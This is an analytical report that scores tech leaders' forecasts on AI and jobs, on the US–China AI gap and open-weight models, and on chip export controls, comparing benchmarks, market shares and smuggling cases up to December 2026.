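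Liability slows change further. A radiologist signs each report, and a patient can sue over a missed tumour. Accountants who sign audits and lawyers who file briefs can also be sued over mistakes. Someone has to be able to catch the software's errors, and Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that you can't safely delegate a task unless you understand it well enough to catch them. Hospitals therefore still have to train radiologists to read scans, even if software does more of the reading.

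Checking AI's output can use up the time that AI saves. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and that software flags 90% of the cancers but also 10% of the healthy scans. It will flag about 104 women, about 99 of them healthy, and a radiologist has to look at every flagged scan. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down for this reason.

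Companies also have to reorganise before a new technology pays off. The economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) how American factories took about forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory around the flow of work. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same approvals, meetings and forms is in a similar position.

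Finally, demand for work can rise when it becomes cheaper. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei began to emphasise this in May 2026. Amodei said that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". A worker who does only that tenth can produce ten times as much. If the price falls and customers buy ten times as much, the number of jobs stays the same. If they buy only three times as much, seven jobs in ten disappear.

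Demand has kept up in some occupations. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, notes that the numbers of radiologists and call-centre workers have held steady or risen. Demand is less likely to keep up in accounting, because a company needs only one set of annual accounts however cheap they become. Amodei's argument also stops working when AI can do the whole job, because no part of it is left for people.

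### Are the open forecasts still plausible?

Amodei's supporters can reply that it is too early to judge him, because his range was one to five years and only 18 months have passed. The early end, May 2026, passed without mass unemployment, but the range extends to May 2030. He repeated the warning in January 2026. In his later remarks about expanding work, he described how jobs might survive partial automation but did not withdraw the forecast.

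The lack of an effect so far should lower confidence in the forecast, but not by much. Suppose someone gave it a 50% chance, spread evenly over the five years. After 18 months without an effect, 35 of those 50 percentage points remain. The chance that it never happens still has its original 50 points, so the forecast's new probability is 35/85, or 41%.

The delays described above can also end suddenly. An employer may keep a worker while AI does 90% of the job, then let the worker go once AI does all of it. In May 2025 Axios described an industry consensus that the shift would come "gradually and then suddenly, perhaps next year". The sudden change did not happen in 2026, but it still could by 2030, particularly if agents keep improving at the pace of the past year.

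But the forecast requires extreme unemployment. The American rate has reached 10% in only three periods since the Second World War, in 1982–83, for one month in 2009, and in 2020. In a labour force of about 170 million, a 10% rate would mean 17 million people out of work, and 20% would mean 34 million.

Suleyman's deadline, August 2027, is much closer, and whether he is right will depend on what "automated" means. If AI only has to be able to do most office tasks, he could be right, since agents have been improving quickly on freelance projects. If companies must have handed those tasks over to AI, he will almost certainly be wrong, since people were still doing about 94% of work tasks without any help from AI at the end of 2025.

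Amodei's forecast will be difficult to score even in 2030. Nobody publishes an official count of entry-level white-collar jobs, so a scorer would have to choose a definition and a starting number. A severe recession could also push unemployment above 10% even without AI, in which case the scorer would have to estimate how many of the job losses AI caused.

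## Were the predictions about the United States and China right?

The tech leaders who forecast that China would overtake the United States in AI within five years were wrong. On most measures, American companies have had the best model since 2023. But China has usually been less than a year behind, so claims that the United States was two or three years ahead were also wrong. The most repeated forecast, that China would be better at AI by 2025, is usually credited to Eric Schmidt, but he was describing the Chinese government's plan.

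### What Schmidt said in 2017

In November 2017, Schmidt spoke at a conference on AI and security in Washington. News reports said he expected China to surpass the United States in AI by 2025. At the time, he was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and led a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation.

The organiser's transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that Schmidt's dates came from the AI strategy that the Chinese government had just announced. In his summary of the strategy, China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He then told the audience to stop for a second, because "the [Chinese] government said that". He was using Beijing's ambitions to argue that the United States needed its own strategy, more money for basic research and easier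 immigration for scientists.

Even his summary went further than the plan. Beijing wanted some Chinese AI technologies and applications to be among the best in the world by 2025, a much smaller goal than being better than the United States overall.

Schmidt gave his own forecast later, when an audience member asked how likely the United States was to remain dominant in five years. He assumed that the American lead would last for those five years while China caught up very fast, and concluded, without giving a probability, that "in five years we'll kind of be at the same level, possibly". He found it "hard to see how China would have passed us" by then.

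Press reports misstated Schmidt's forecast. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* presents the Chinese plan's date as his forecast in its headline. The article links the timeline to the plan and quotes part of his own forecast, but leaves out the sentence containing "possibly". It also quotes him as saying "and then" China will catch up, which implies that this will happen after the five years. The transcript, which CNAS edited for clarity, has no "then". Military.com's *Google Exec* opens by stating that China will surpass the United States in seven years if America doesn't change its mindset. Further down, it quotes Schmidt saying "The government said that", so anyone who read the whole article could have spotted the mistake.

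The two versions of the forecast were not equally accurate, and the reported one was wrong. At the end of 2025, the best American model scored 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many separate tests, and the best Chinese model scored 145. No Chinese model had yet matched o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed the leading American ones.

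Schmidt's actual forecast was for November 2022. He correctly predicted that China would not be ahead by then. His prediction about parity cannot be scored because he said "possibly". Without that word, it would have been wrong, since OpenAI released GPT-4 four months after the deadline and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024. If near-equality on one popular leaderboard counts as parity, China reached it in February 2025, which gives a lateness ratio of about 1.5.

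### Kai-Fu Lee's case for China

Lee ran Google's business in China before founding Sinovation Ventures, which invests in AI start-ups in both countries. In September 2018, while promoting his book *AI Superpowers*, he told a San Francisco conference that China would take the lead in AI in five years, according to *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* in The Register. Xing (2018) reported in China Daily's *A tale of two tech giants* that the book predicted a slight lead.

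Lee argued that the big discovery, deep learning, had already happened. The United States was at least ten years ahead in basic research, but academics published openly, and new ideas travelled from Silicon Valley to Beijing within hours. The country best at turning known methods into products would therefore win. He thought this favoured China, which had fiercely competitive entrepreneurs, a supportive government and three times as many mobile internet users as the United States. Those users generated data, and he compared data to oil and China to Saudi Arabia.

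The five-year forecast was wrong. When it came due in September 2023, no Chinese company had matched GPT-4, which was then six months old. More than eight years have now passed since the forecast, so its lateness ratio (time elapsed divided by time predicted) is at least 1.6.

Lee said the United States could win back the lead only if an American company produced another innovation as disruptive as deep learning, and he put the odds of that at less than 10%. Four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made large language models (AI trained on huge amounts of text) famous. ChatGPT used a design that Google researchers had published in 2017, before Lee's book came out. Whether language models count as such an innovation is debatable, since they are themselves a form of deep learning. If they do count, a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81.

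He also named the seven companies he thought capable of such a breakthrough: Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The list did not include OpenAI, which already existed. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not yet been founded.

The argument about data failed for a related reason. China's advantage was in records of what people bought and watched, which help apps make recommendations. Language models learn mostly from text, and much of the useful text was on the public internet, where American companies could collect it too. Computing power turned out to be scarcer than data, and American companies had more computing power.

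Other parts of the argument have held up better. Ideas did cross the Pacific quickly, though in months instead of hours. Chinese companies have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, far less than ten years. Lee was also right that China would be strong at putting AI to use. His book forecast that the two countries would be level in self-driving cars and other autonomous machines within five years. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week in 2025. Baidu's Apollo Go completed 11 million driverless rides, an average of about 210,000 a week. The two countries were competing seriously in self-driving cars by then, two years after Lee's date.

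Lee's forecast with the shortest timeline was that China could pass the United States in business AI in as few as two years. It comes from NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, a brief notice of a talk in New York. The forecast cannot be scored because it is hedged with "could" and there is no agreed way to measure business AI. It also conflicts with his book, which predicted that the United States would still be well ahead in business AI after five years.

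### Estimates of the American lead

After 2017, tech leaders more often estimated the current gap between the United States and China than forecast a future one. Governments base policy on these estimates, and we can check them against measurements from the same period.

In May 2024, Schmidt told a conference in Washington that the United States was ahead of China in AI by "two or three years, probably", which he called an eternity, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. That month, a Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 for the first time, 14 months after GPT-4's release. That 14-month gap is the largest in Epoch's data, and a little over half of Schmidt's lower figure.

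Six months later he had reversed his view. The Harvard Crimson reported that he told a Harvard forum the United States was falling behind. He attributed this to China's plentiful electricity and its subsidies, and admitted that he had expected limits on chip sales to hold China back for longer. The Crimson paraphrased the claim about falling behind, so it deserves some caution after what happened in 2017. But in December 2024 he told ABC News much the same thing, that he used to think the United States was a couple of years ahead and that China had caught up in six months.

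Schmidt was right about the direction. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched the best American model from about four months earlier. But the United States was still ahead, and his estimate of the American lead had changed by at least two years in six months, while the measured gap stayed between four and 14 months for three years. By September 2025 he had changed his emphasis again, saying that Chinese companies cared less about AGI than about building AI into everyday products, which is close to what Lee had argued in 2018.

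In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", a week after saying the United States was "well ahead". He complained that American states might produce 50 new regulations while Beijing subsidised energy for companies that used Chinese chips. Later the same day he backtracked in an Nvidia statement, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that it was vital for America to win, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*.

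None of Huang's remarks can be scored as a forecast, because he gave no date and didn't say what winning would mean. In April 2025 he had called the competition an "infinite race", which would have no winner. His claim that China was "nanoseconds" behind was wrong, since Chinese models were then more than six months behind. Huang also had a direct financial interest, because the US government had barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, a market he valued at $50 billion.

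The heads of the AI companies made more careful estimates. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's V3 model came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the American lead was hard to measure but was "not a huge amount of time". In January 2026, Hassabis told CNBC that Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind, but that Chinese companies had not yet shown they could go beyond the frontier.

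| Date | Speaker | Estimate of the US lead | Measured lead at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Schmidt | Two or three years | 14 months |
| Nov 2024 | Schmidt | None, with China moving ahead | At least 4 months |
| Jan 2025 | Amodei | 7–10 months (DeepSeek's V3) | About 4 months (DeepSeek's next model, R1) |
| May 2025 | Altman | "Not a huge amount of time" | 4–14 months; no number to check |
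| Nov 2025 | Huang | "Nanoseconds" | More than 6 months |
| Jan 2026 | Hassabis | "A matter of months" | About 8 months |

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all compete with Chinese companies and test those companies' models, which probably helps their forecasts. Amodei's estimate is the most useful of the six because he named a model and gave a range, so other people could check it.

### Did open models fade?

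Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment fund, forecast in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that it would become much harder for these models to compete. AI companies had once published their best methods but now kept them secret, and he expected the companies with the secrets to pull ahead of everyone else.

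The forecast has no deadline, so it cannot be scored, but two and a half years of evidence mostly go against it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how old the matching closed model was when each major open model came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, with no sign of a steady decline.

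Aschenbrenner's supporters can point to Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 7 points in August 2024 to 49 in March 2026. Epoch AI once estimated the average gap between open and closed models at three months, and its estimate for the first months of 2026 was four. So the gap may have grown a little, but open models have kept up with very fast progress at the frontier.

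His argument didn't account for distillation, in which a company asks a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Keeping a method secret doesn't prevent this, because a rival can learn much of what the method achieved from the model's answers. In July 2026 Chris McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that the three leading American labs and the White House had all accused Chinese companies of distillation on a huge scale. He noted that Kimi K3 often identified itself as Anthropic's Claude. But distillation replaces only part of the training process, and Chinese labs have contributed methods of their own, such as DeepSeek's simpler way of training R1 to reason.

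### Why the measures disagree

People can cite credible figures from 2026 to argue either that China has caught up with the United States in AI or that it hasn't. The figures differ because they come from different tests and use different units.

For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and works out how long ago the best American model had roughly the same score. From 2023 to December 2025, this gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months.

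Stanford HAI's headline figure, a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026, comes from their Arena scores of 1,503 and 1,464. Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. A 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure means very little because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the votes would be the same but the gap would shrink to 1.6%.

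Stanford HAI concludes that the gap has "effectively closed". According to its list of highlights, American and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025, a claim Business Today (2026) repeated. As with Schmidt's speech, the short version makes a stronger claim than the long one. The detailed comparison puts R1 five points behind the American leader in February 2025, though according to another passage DeepSeek briefly passed the American models.

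Research cited by Stanford HAI suggests that companies can improve their Arena ranking by adapting to the site and privately testing several versions of a model. Arena votes are also weak evidence of how models perform on hard tasks, because several models can answer most people's everyday questions well.

The choice of test matters even more than the choice of unit. In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine tests and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, the gap was about two months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of them were not public. This is how V4 Pro compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on some of them:

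| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Maths competition problems (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Maths competition problems (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

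Both models scored near the maximum on the maths problems, so those scores barely distinguish them. To combine such different results, CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro on this scale, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

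CAISI belongs to the American government, which has an interest in the answer, but Artificial Analysis, a private company that ranks AI models, later found something similar. In autumn 2026 it made many of its tests secret so that developers could not train for them. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model then grew from 3 points to 12, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026). Sridhar Ramaswamy, who runs the cloud company Snowflake, asked whether open models had really been catching up or whether the tests had leaked. Nathan Lambert, a supporter of open models, agreed that the old ranking had overrated them.

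Kimi K3's results varied widely between tests. After its release in July 2026, it ranked third in the world for model intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026). Its developer, Moonshot, published results on 35 tests, and scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counted 12 on which K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol. The British and American governments then tested its hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never took full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. These results were preliminary and covered only one field,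 so they can't show how far behind K3 was in others.

Even in hacking, Chinese models have been getting closer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models performed like closed models four to seven months older, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Raschka put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though neither Kimi nor the older Claude model it matched had changed. A gap measured in time grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so a figure taken at a launch makes the follower look closer than a later one would.

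A gap of many points can also amount to only a few months if the leader is improving quickly. That may be why Artificial Analysis's 12-point gap sounded alarming in November, while the three-month gap Raschka calculated from another of the company's indexes sounded modest.

| Source | Period | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Best American and Chinese | 7 months on average |
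| Stanford HAI | Mar 2026 | Best American and Chinese | 39 Arena points, or 2.7% |
| CAISI | Apr 2026 | American frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Jan–May 2026 | Best closed and open | 4 months on average |
| McGuire | July 2026 | American and Chinese in general | 6–8 months |
| Raschka | 3 Dec 2026 | Best closed and open | 93 days |

The secret tests are the best evidence of national capability because developers can't prepare for them. They suggest that China was about six to eight months behind the United States for much of 2026. Similarly, CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025.

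All of these figures cover only models that the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The figures also describe only the past, so they can't show how long China will need to reach the current American level.

### Open against closed, and China against the United States

Three of the figures above compare open-weight models with closed ones, but people often quote such figures as though they compared China with the United States. The two comparisons are different, but they give similar results because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, while the leading American ones are closed, as Epoch notes.

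In August 2024, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 came within 7 Arena points of the leader. The narrow gap showed that an American company was giving away a model nearly as good as its American rivals' products, but it didn't measure how Chinese models compared. In March 2026, the best Chinese model on Arena was Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, a closed model with 1,464 points. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5, had 1,454, so a comparison of open models alone would have left out China's leading model.

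The United States still makes open models. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026. Raschka puts it 177 days behind the frontier, 84 days further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. So China is about three months behind overall but about three months ahead among open models. Huang was right when he said in August 2025 that China makes the vast majority of the leading open models.

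The distinction between open models and Chinese models affects policy. A law that restricted open models would apply to Ergo as well as Kimi, while a ban on Chinese models would also cover closed ones like Dola-Seed. A leader who says that open models are catching up may be making an argument about prices or business strategy rather than about which country is ahead.

Having the best open models also doesn't mean that many people use them. OpenRouter is a service that developers use to reach many companies' models. Dax Raad, a co-founder of the software company OpenCode, estimated that a single rack of Nvidia servers, costing $6–7 million, could have handled nearly all of OpenRouter's DeepSeek traffic on 27 October 2026, according to VnExpress. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and its figures leave out everyone who downloads a model and runs it privately. But the estimate is a reason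 to doubt that China is close to "winning developers worldwide", which Huang said America had to do.

### Forecasts that are still open

The last goal in Schmidt's summary of the Chinese plan is to dominate the AI industries by 2030, four years from now. Judging whether China has succeeded will require choosing a measure, since it could lead in open models, robotaxis or factory robots and still not have the best language model.

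The State of AI Report made a narrower forecast that would be easier to settle. It predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* treats the question as unresolved and adds that a Chinese model would have to hold first place long enough to change how investors and customers see the race. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that Raschka used, scoring 368 to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337.

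## Did chip export controls have the effects that leaders predicted?

Jensen Huang predicted that American limits on chip exports would make Nvidia lose its business in China and strengthen Chinese chipmakers. Dario Amodei predicted that the same limits, if the government enforced them well, would keep China from building the most powerful AI. So far Huang has been mostly right about Nvidia's sales, and Chinese companies are short of computing power, as Amodei expected. But both men also made claims about how China would have done under a different policy, which nobody can observe.

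### How the controls changed

The US government requires a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. The first rules, from 2022, covered Nvidia's H100 but not the H800, a weaker version for Chinese customers. In October 2023 the government banned the H800 too. It still allowed the H20, which is less efficient for training models but more efficient for running them, according to Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. During 2025 the government stopped H20 sales and then allowed them again. In early 2026 it moved to allow the H200, a much more powerful chip. By then Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, according to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

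Until November the rules covered sales of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could legally rent time on banned chips in a Malaysian data centre. On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against this, which it said was meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers.

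### The two forecasts

In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that the controls had failed, arguing that they were pushing Chinese customers towards Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, and giving Chinese chipmakers the motivation and state support to improve faster. According to 刘, he has also said that if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, it would be a danger sign for Nvidia and American technology. He gave no deadlines.

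Amodei argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026–27. He said several American companies would "definitely" have that many chips. If China had them too, both countries would have such AI, and China might then take the lead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China didn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time. He argued that well-enforced export controls were "the only thing" that could keep China from getting the chips.

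DeepSeek had just trained a strong model cheaply, which many people took as proof that chips mattered less. Amodei replied that companies use the savings to train smarter models. If a new method doubles what each chip can do, a company with a million chips still has ten times the computing power of a company with 100,000.

Both men had money at stake. Huang, who wants to sell more chips in China, told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had given $25 million to President Trump's ballroom project. The donation came a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that the donation led to the decision, but Huang was trying to change the policy whose effects he was forecasting.

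Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits if they have fewer chips. It also needs chips, and those that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to other buyers. But Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). Amodei was therefore criticising one of his shareholders when he called H200 sales to China "crazy" and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). That makes it more likely that he believes what he says, though he could still be wrong.

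The two forecasts could both be correct, because Huang was talking mainly about who makes and sells chips, and Amodei about who has the best models in a particular two-year period. Controls could slow Chinese AI in 2026 and still leave China with a stronger chip industry in 2032. Much of the disagreement is about timing. The effect Amodei predicted matters more if the next year or two is decisive for AI, and the effect Huang predicted matters more if the competition lasts for decades.

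### Nvidia's share and Huawei's output

Huang told AP that Nvidia had "about 95% market share" in China before the controls. In 2025 it had 55% and Huawei had 20%, according to 刘. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia had 34% and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

Huang was right about the direction of the market, but Huawei had not taken it over by mid-2026. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported in June that Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia in China, which doesn't match IDC's later count. Huang told AP that the controls had "banned Nvidia out of China", but Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share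 Falls* (2026). The end of H200 shipments will push Nvidia's share down further.

Huawei's share also rises when Nvidia sells fewer chips, so a rising share doesn't prove that Huawei is making many more. A rough calculation separates the two effects. It assumes that IDC counts units and that the 2025 shares held throughout that year. For every 100 chips sold in China in the first half of 2025, Nvidia sold 55 and Huawei 20. A 44% drop leaves Nvidia with 31 chips. If those are 34% of the market, the whole market is now about 91 chips, and Huawei's 28% share is about 25. So Huawei's sales grew by roughly a quarter in a year, while the market shrank by about a tenth. Nvidia's rivals together replaced only about 60% of the chips it no longer sold.

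Beijing also caused some of Nvidia's losses. China Money Network lists Washington's restrictions alongside Beijing's promotion of local chips and its requirement that companies get approval to import Nvidia's. Huang's supporters can argue that Beijing did this because Washington had shown it could cut off supply, and 刘 reports that customers now put reliable supply ahead of performance. But China's main programmes to build its own chip industry began years before the controls, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out. Beijing already wanted to replace Nvidia, so the controls caused only part of Huawei's growth.

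Chinese chipmakers still lag far behind in the total computing power they produce. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans, which estimates that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese factories lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits and can't yet mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and the percentages are projections. But even if they are too low by a factor of five, Huawei would produce at most a fifth as much as Nvidia.

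### How many chips China got

Taken literally, Amodei's worst case has already happened. If IDC's shares count units, Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 34% of the AI chips Chinese customers bought in the first half of 2026, which puts the total at about two million. Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44% from a year earlier, so Nvidia alone must have shipped about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025.

But most of these chips are weaker than the ones American companies use, and they are spread among many buyers. Amodei was thinking of the best chips, as he made clear by arguing that Washington should also ban the H20. Spending is a better guide than chip counts, and Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, from September 2026, puts China's AI build-out at 15–20% of American investment.

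Chinese companies have also used banned chips. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on them. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in South-East Asian data centres. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

Amodei had written that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be too many to smuggle. The Supermicro case, at $2.5 billion, falls between his two dollar figures. At his estimate of about $20,000 per chip, that sum would buy at most 125,000 chips. The charges cover only the servers that investigators know about, but smuggling a million chips would take at least eight schemes of that size.

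Huang long denied that smugglers were getting Nvidia's best chips into China. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that, "regretfully", he now believed people were smuggling computers that contain Nvidia's chips. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to companies that build them into computers (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). He also said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for diverting chips, on a no-sell list in June 2025 (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

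The earlier denials are a reason to discount what he says about how the controls are working. They concerned his own products, which he should know better than almost anyone, and officials were relying on the denials. They don't count as missed forecasts, though, because they were claims about the present.

The table gives verdicts on the main claims.

| Speaker | Claim | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
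|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Nvidia loses the Chinese market to Huawei | Nvidia's share fell from 95% to 34%; Huawei has 28% | Cannot be scored (no date), but the direction was right |
| Huang | Controls speed up Chinese chipmaking | Huawei's sales up by perhaps a quarter in a year | Cannot be scored (nothing to compare with) |
| Amodei | Several American companies have millions of chips by 2026–27 | OpenAI used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to train GPT-6 Astra, with 400,000 on the way | Still open |
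| Amodei | Only well-enforced controls can keep China from getting millions of chips | About two million sold in six months, mostly weaker ones; enforcement was patchy | Cannot be scored (condition not met) |
| Anthropic | If Washington closes the loopholes, it may lock in a lead of 12–24 months by 2028 | The lead was about 6–8 months for much of 2026 | Cannot be scored ("may") |

### Why the main claims are conditional forecasts

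Both men's main claims depend on what the US government does, and it can try only one policy at a time. Some forecasting platforms handle such conditional forecasts by cancelling every bet whose condition fails. For example, they refund bets on growth "if the tax passes" when the tax doesn't pass.

The method works only when people agree on whether the condition was met. Otherwise, a scorer has no neutral way to choose between their accounts. Amodei's condition was that the controls be well enforced. Since he wrote, the government has stopped and restarted sales of one chip, allowed a stronger one, and left remote access open for almost two years. Amodei can fairly say that nobody has tried the policy he recommended, while Huang can say that the controls were strict enough to anger Beijing and cost Nvidia its customers, so his condition was met.

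Both men can also explain almost any outcome, which makes their forecasts of little use to policymakers, even if the arguments behind them are sensible. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the controls had been "incredibly successful", and that Chinese models were close behind only because of the companies' talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. By that reasoning, a wide gap shows that the controls work, and a narrow one shows that Washington should tighten them. Huang can treat any advance by Huawei as proof that the controls backfired, and any weakness as a reason why China would still buy from Nvidia.

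Such a forecast can be scored only if the speaker states the condition, the outcome and the date in advance. Anthropic comes closest with its range of 12–24 months, but it would need to drop the "may" and say which rules count as closing the loopholes. Huang could forecast that, if the controls stay in place, Huawei will be selling AI chips in large numbers outside China by 2028. Amodei wrote in 2025 that there were no noteworthy clusters of Huawei's AI chips abroad, so a sizeable one would be easy to notice.

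### Evidence that can still count

Nvidia's sales in China didn't recover after Washington allowed the H200, which suggests that the controls weren't the main thing keeping Chinese customers away. 刘 reports that Chinese companies had little interest in the chip. This weakens the case that lifting the controls now would win the market back, but it doesn't refute Huang's original warning, because he can reply that the controls had already done the damage by 2026.

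Chinese developers' own statements are useful evidence because they often go against the speaker's interest. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Tencent said its next AI model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), an article on how Chinese AI companies are coping with the shortage of computing power, notes that DeepSeek began limiting chat use on 15 November. The new American rule took effect four days later, so it can't have caused that shortage. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) estimates that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

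Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. If imports wouldn't slow Chinese chipmaking, then blocking them probably didn't speed it up much, which also bears on Huang's forecast. But the executive wants the chips and so has a reason to say this.

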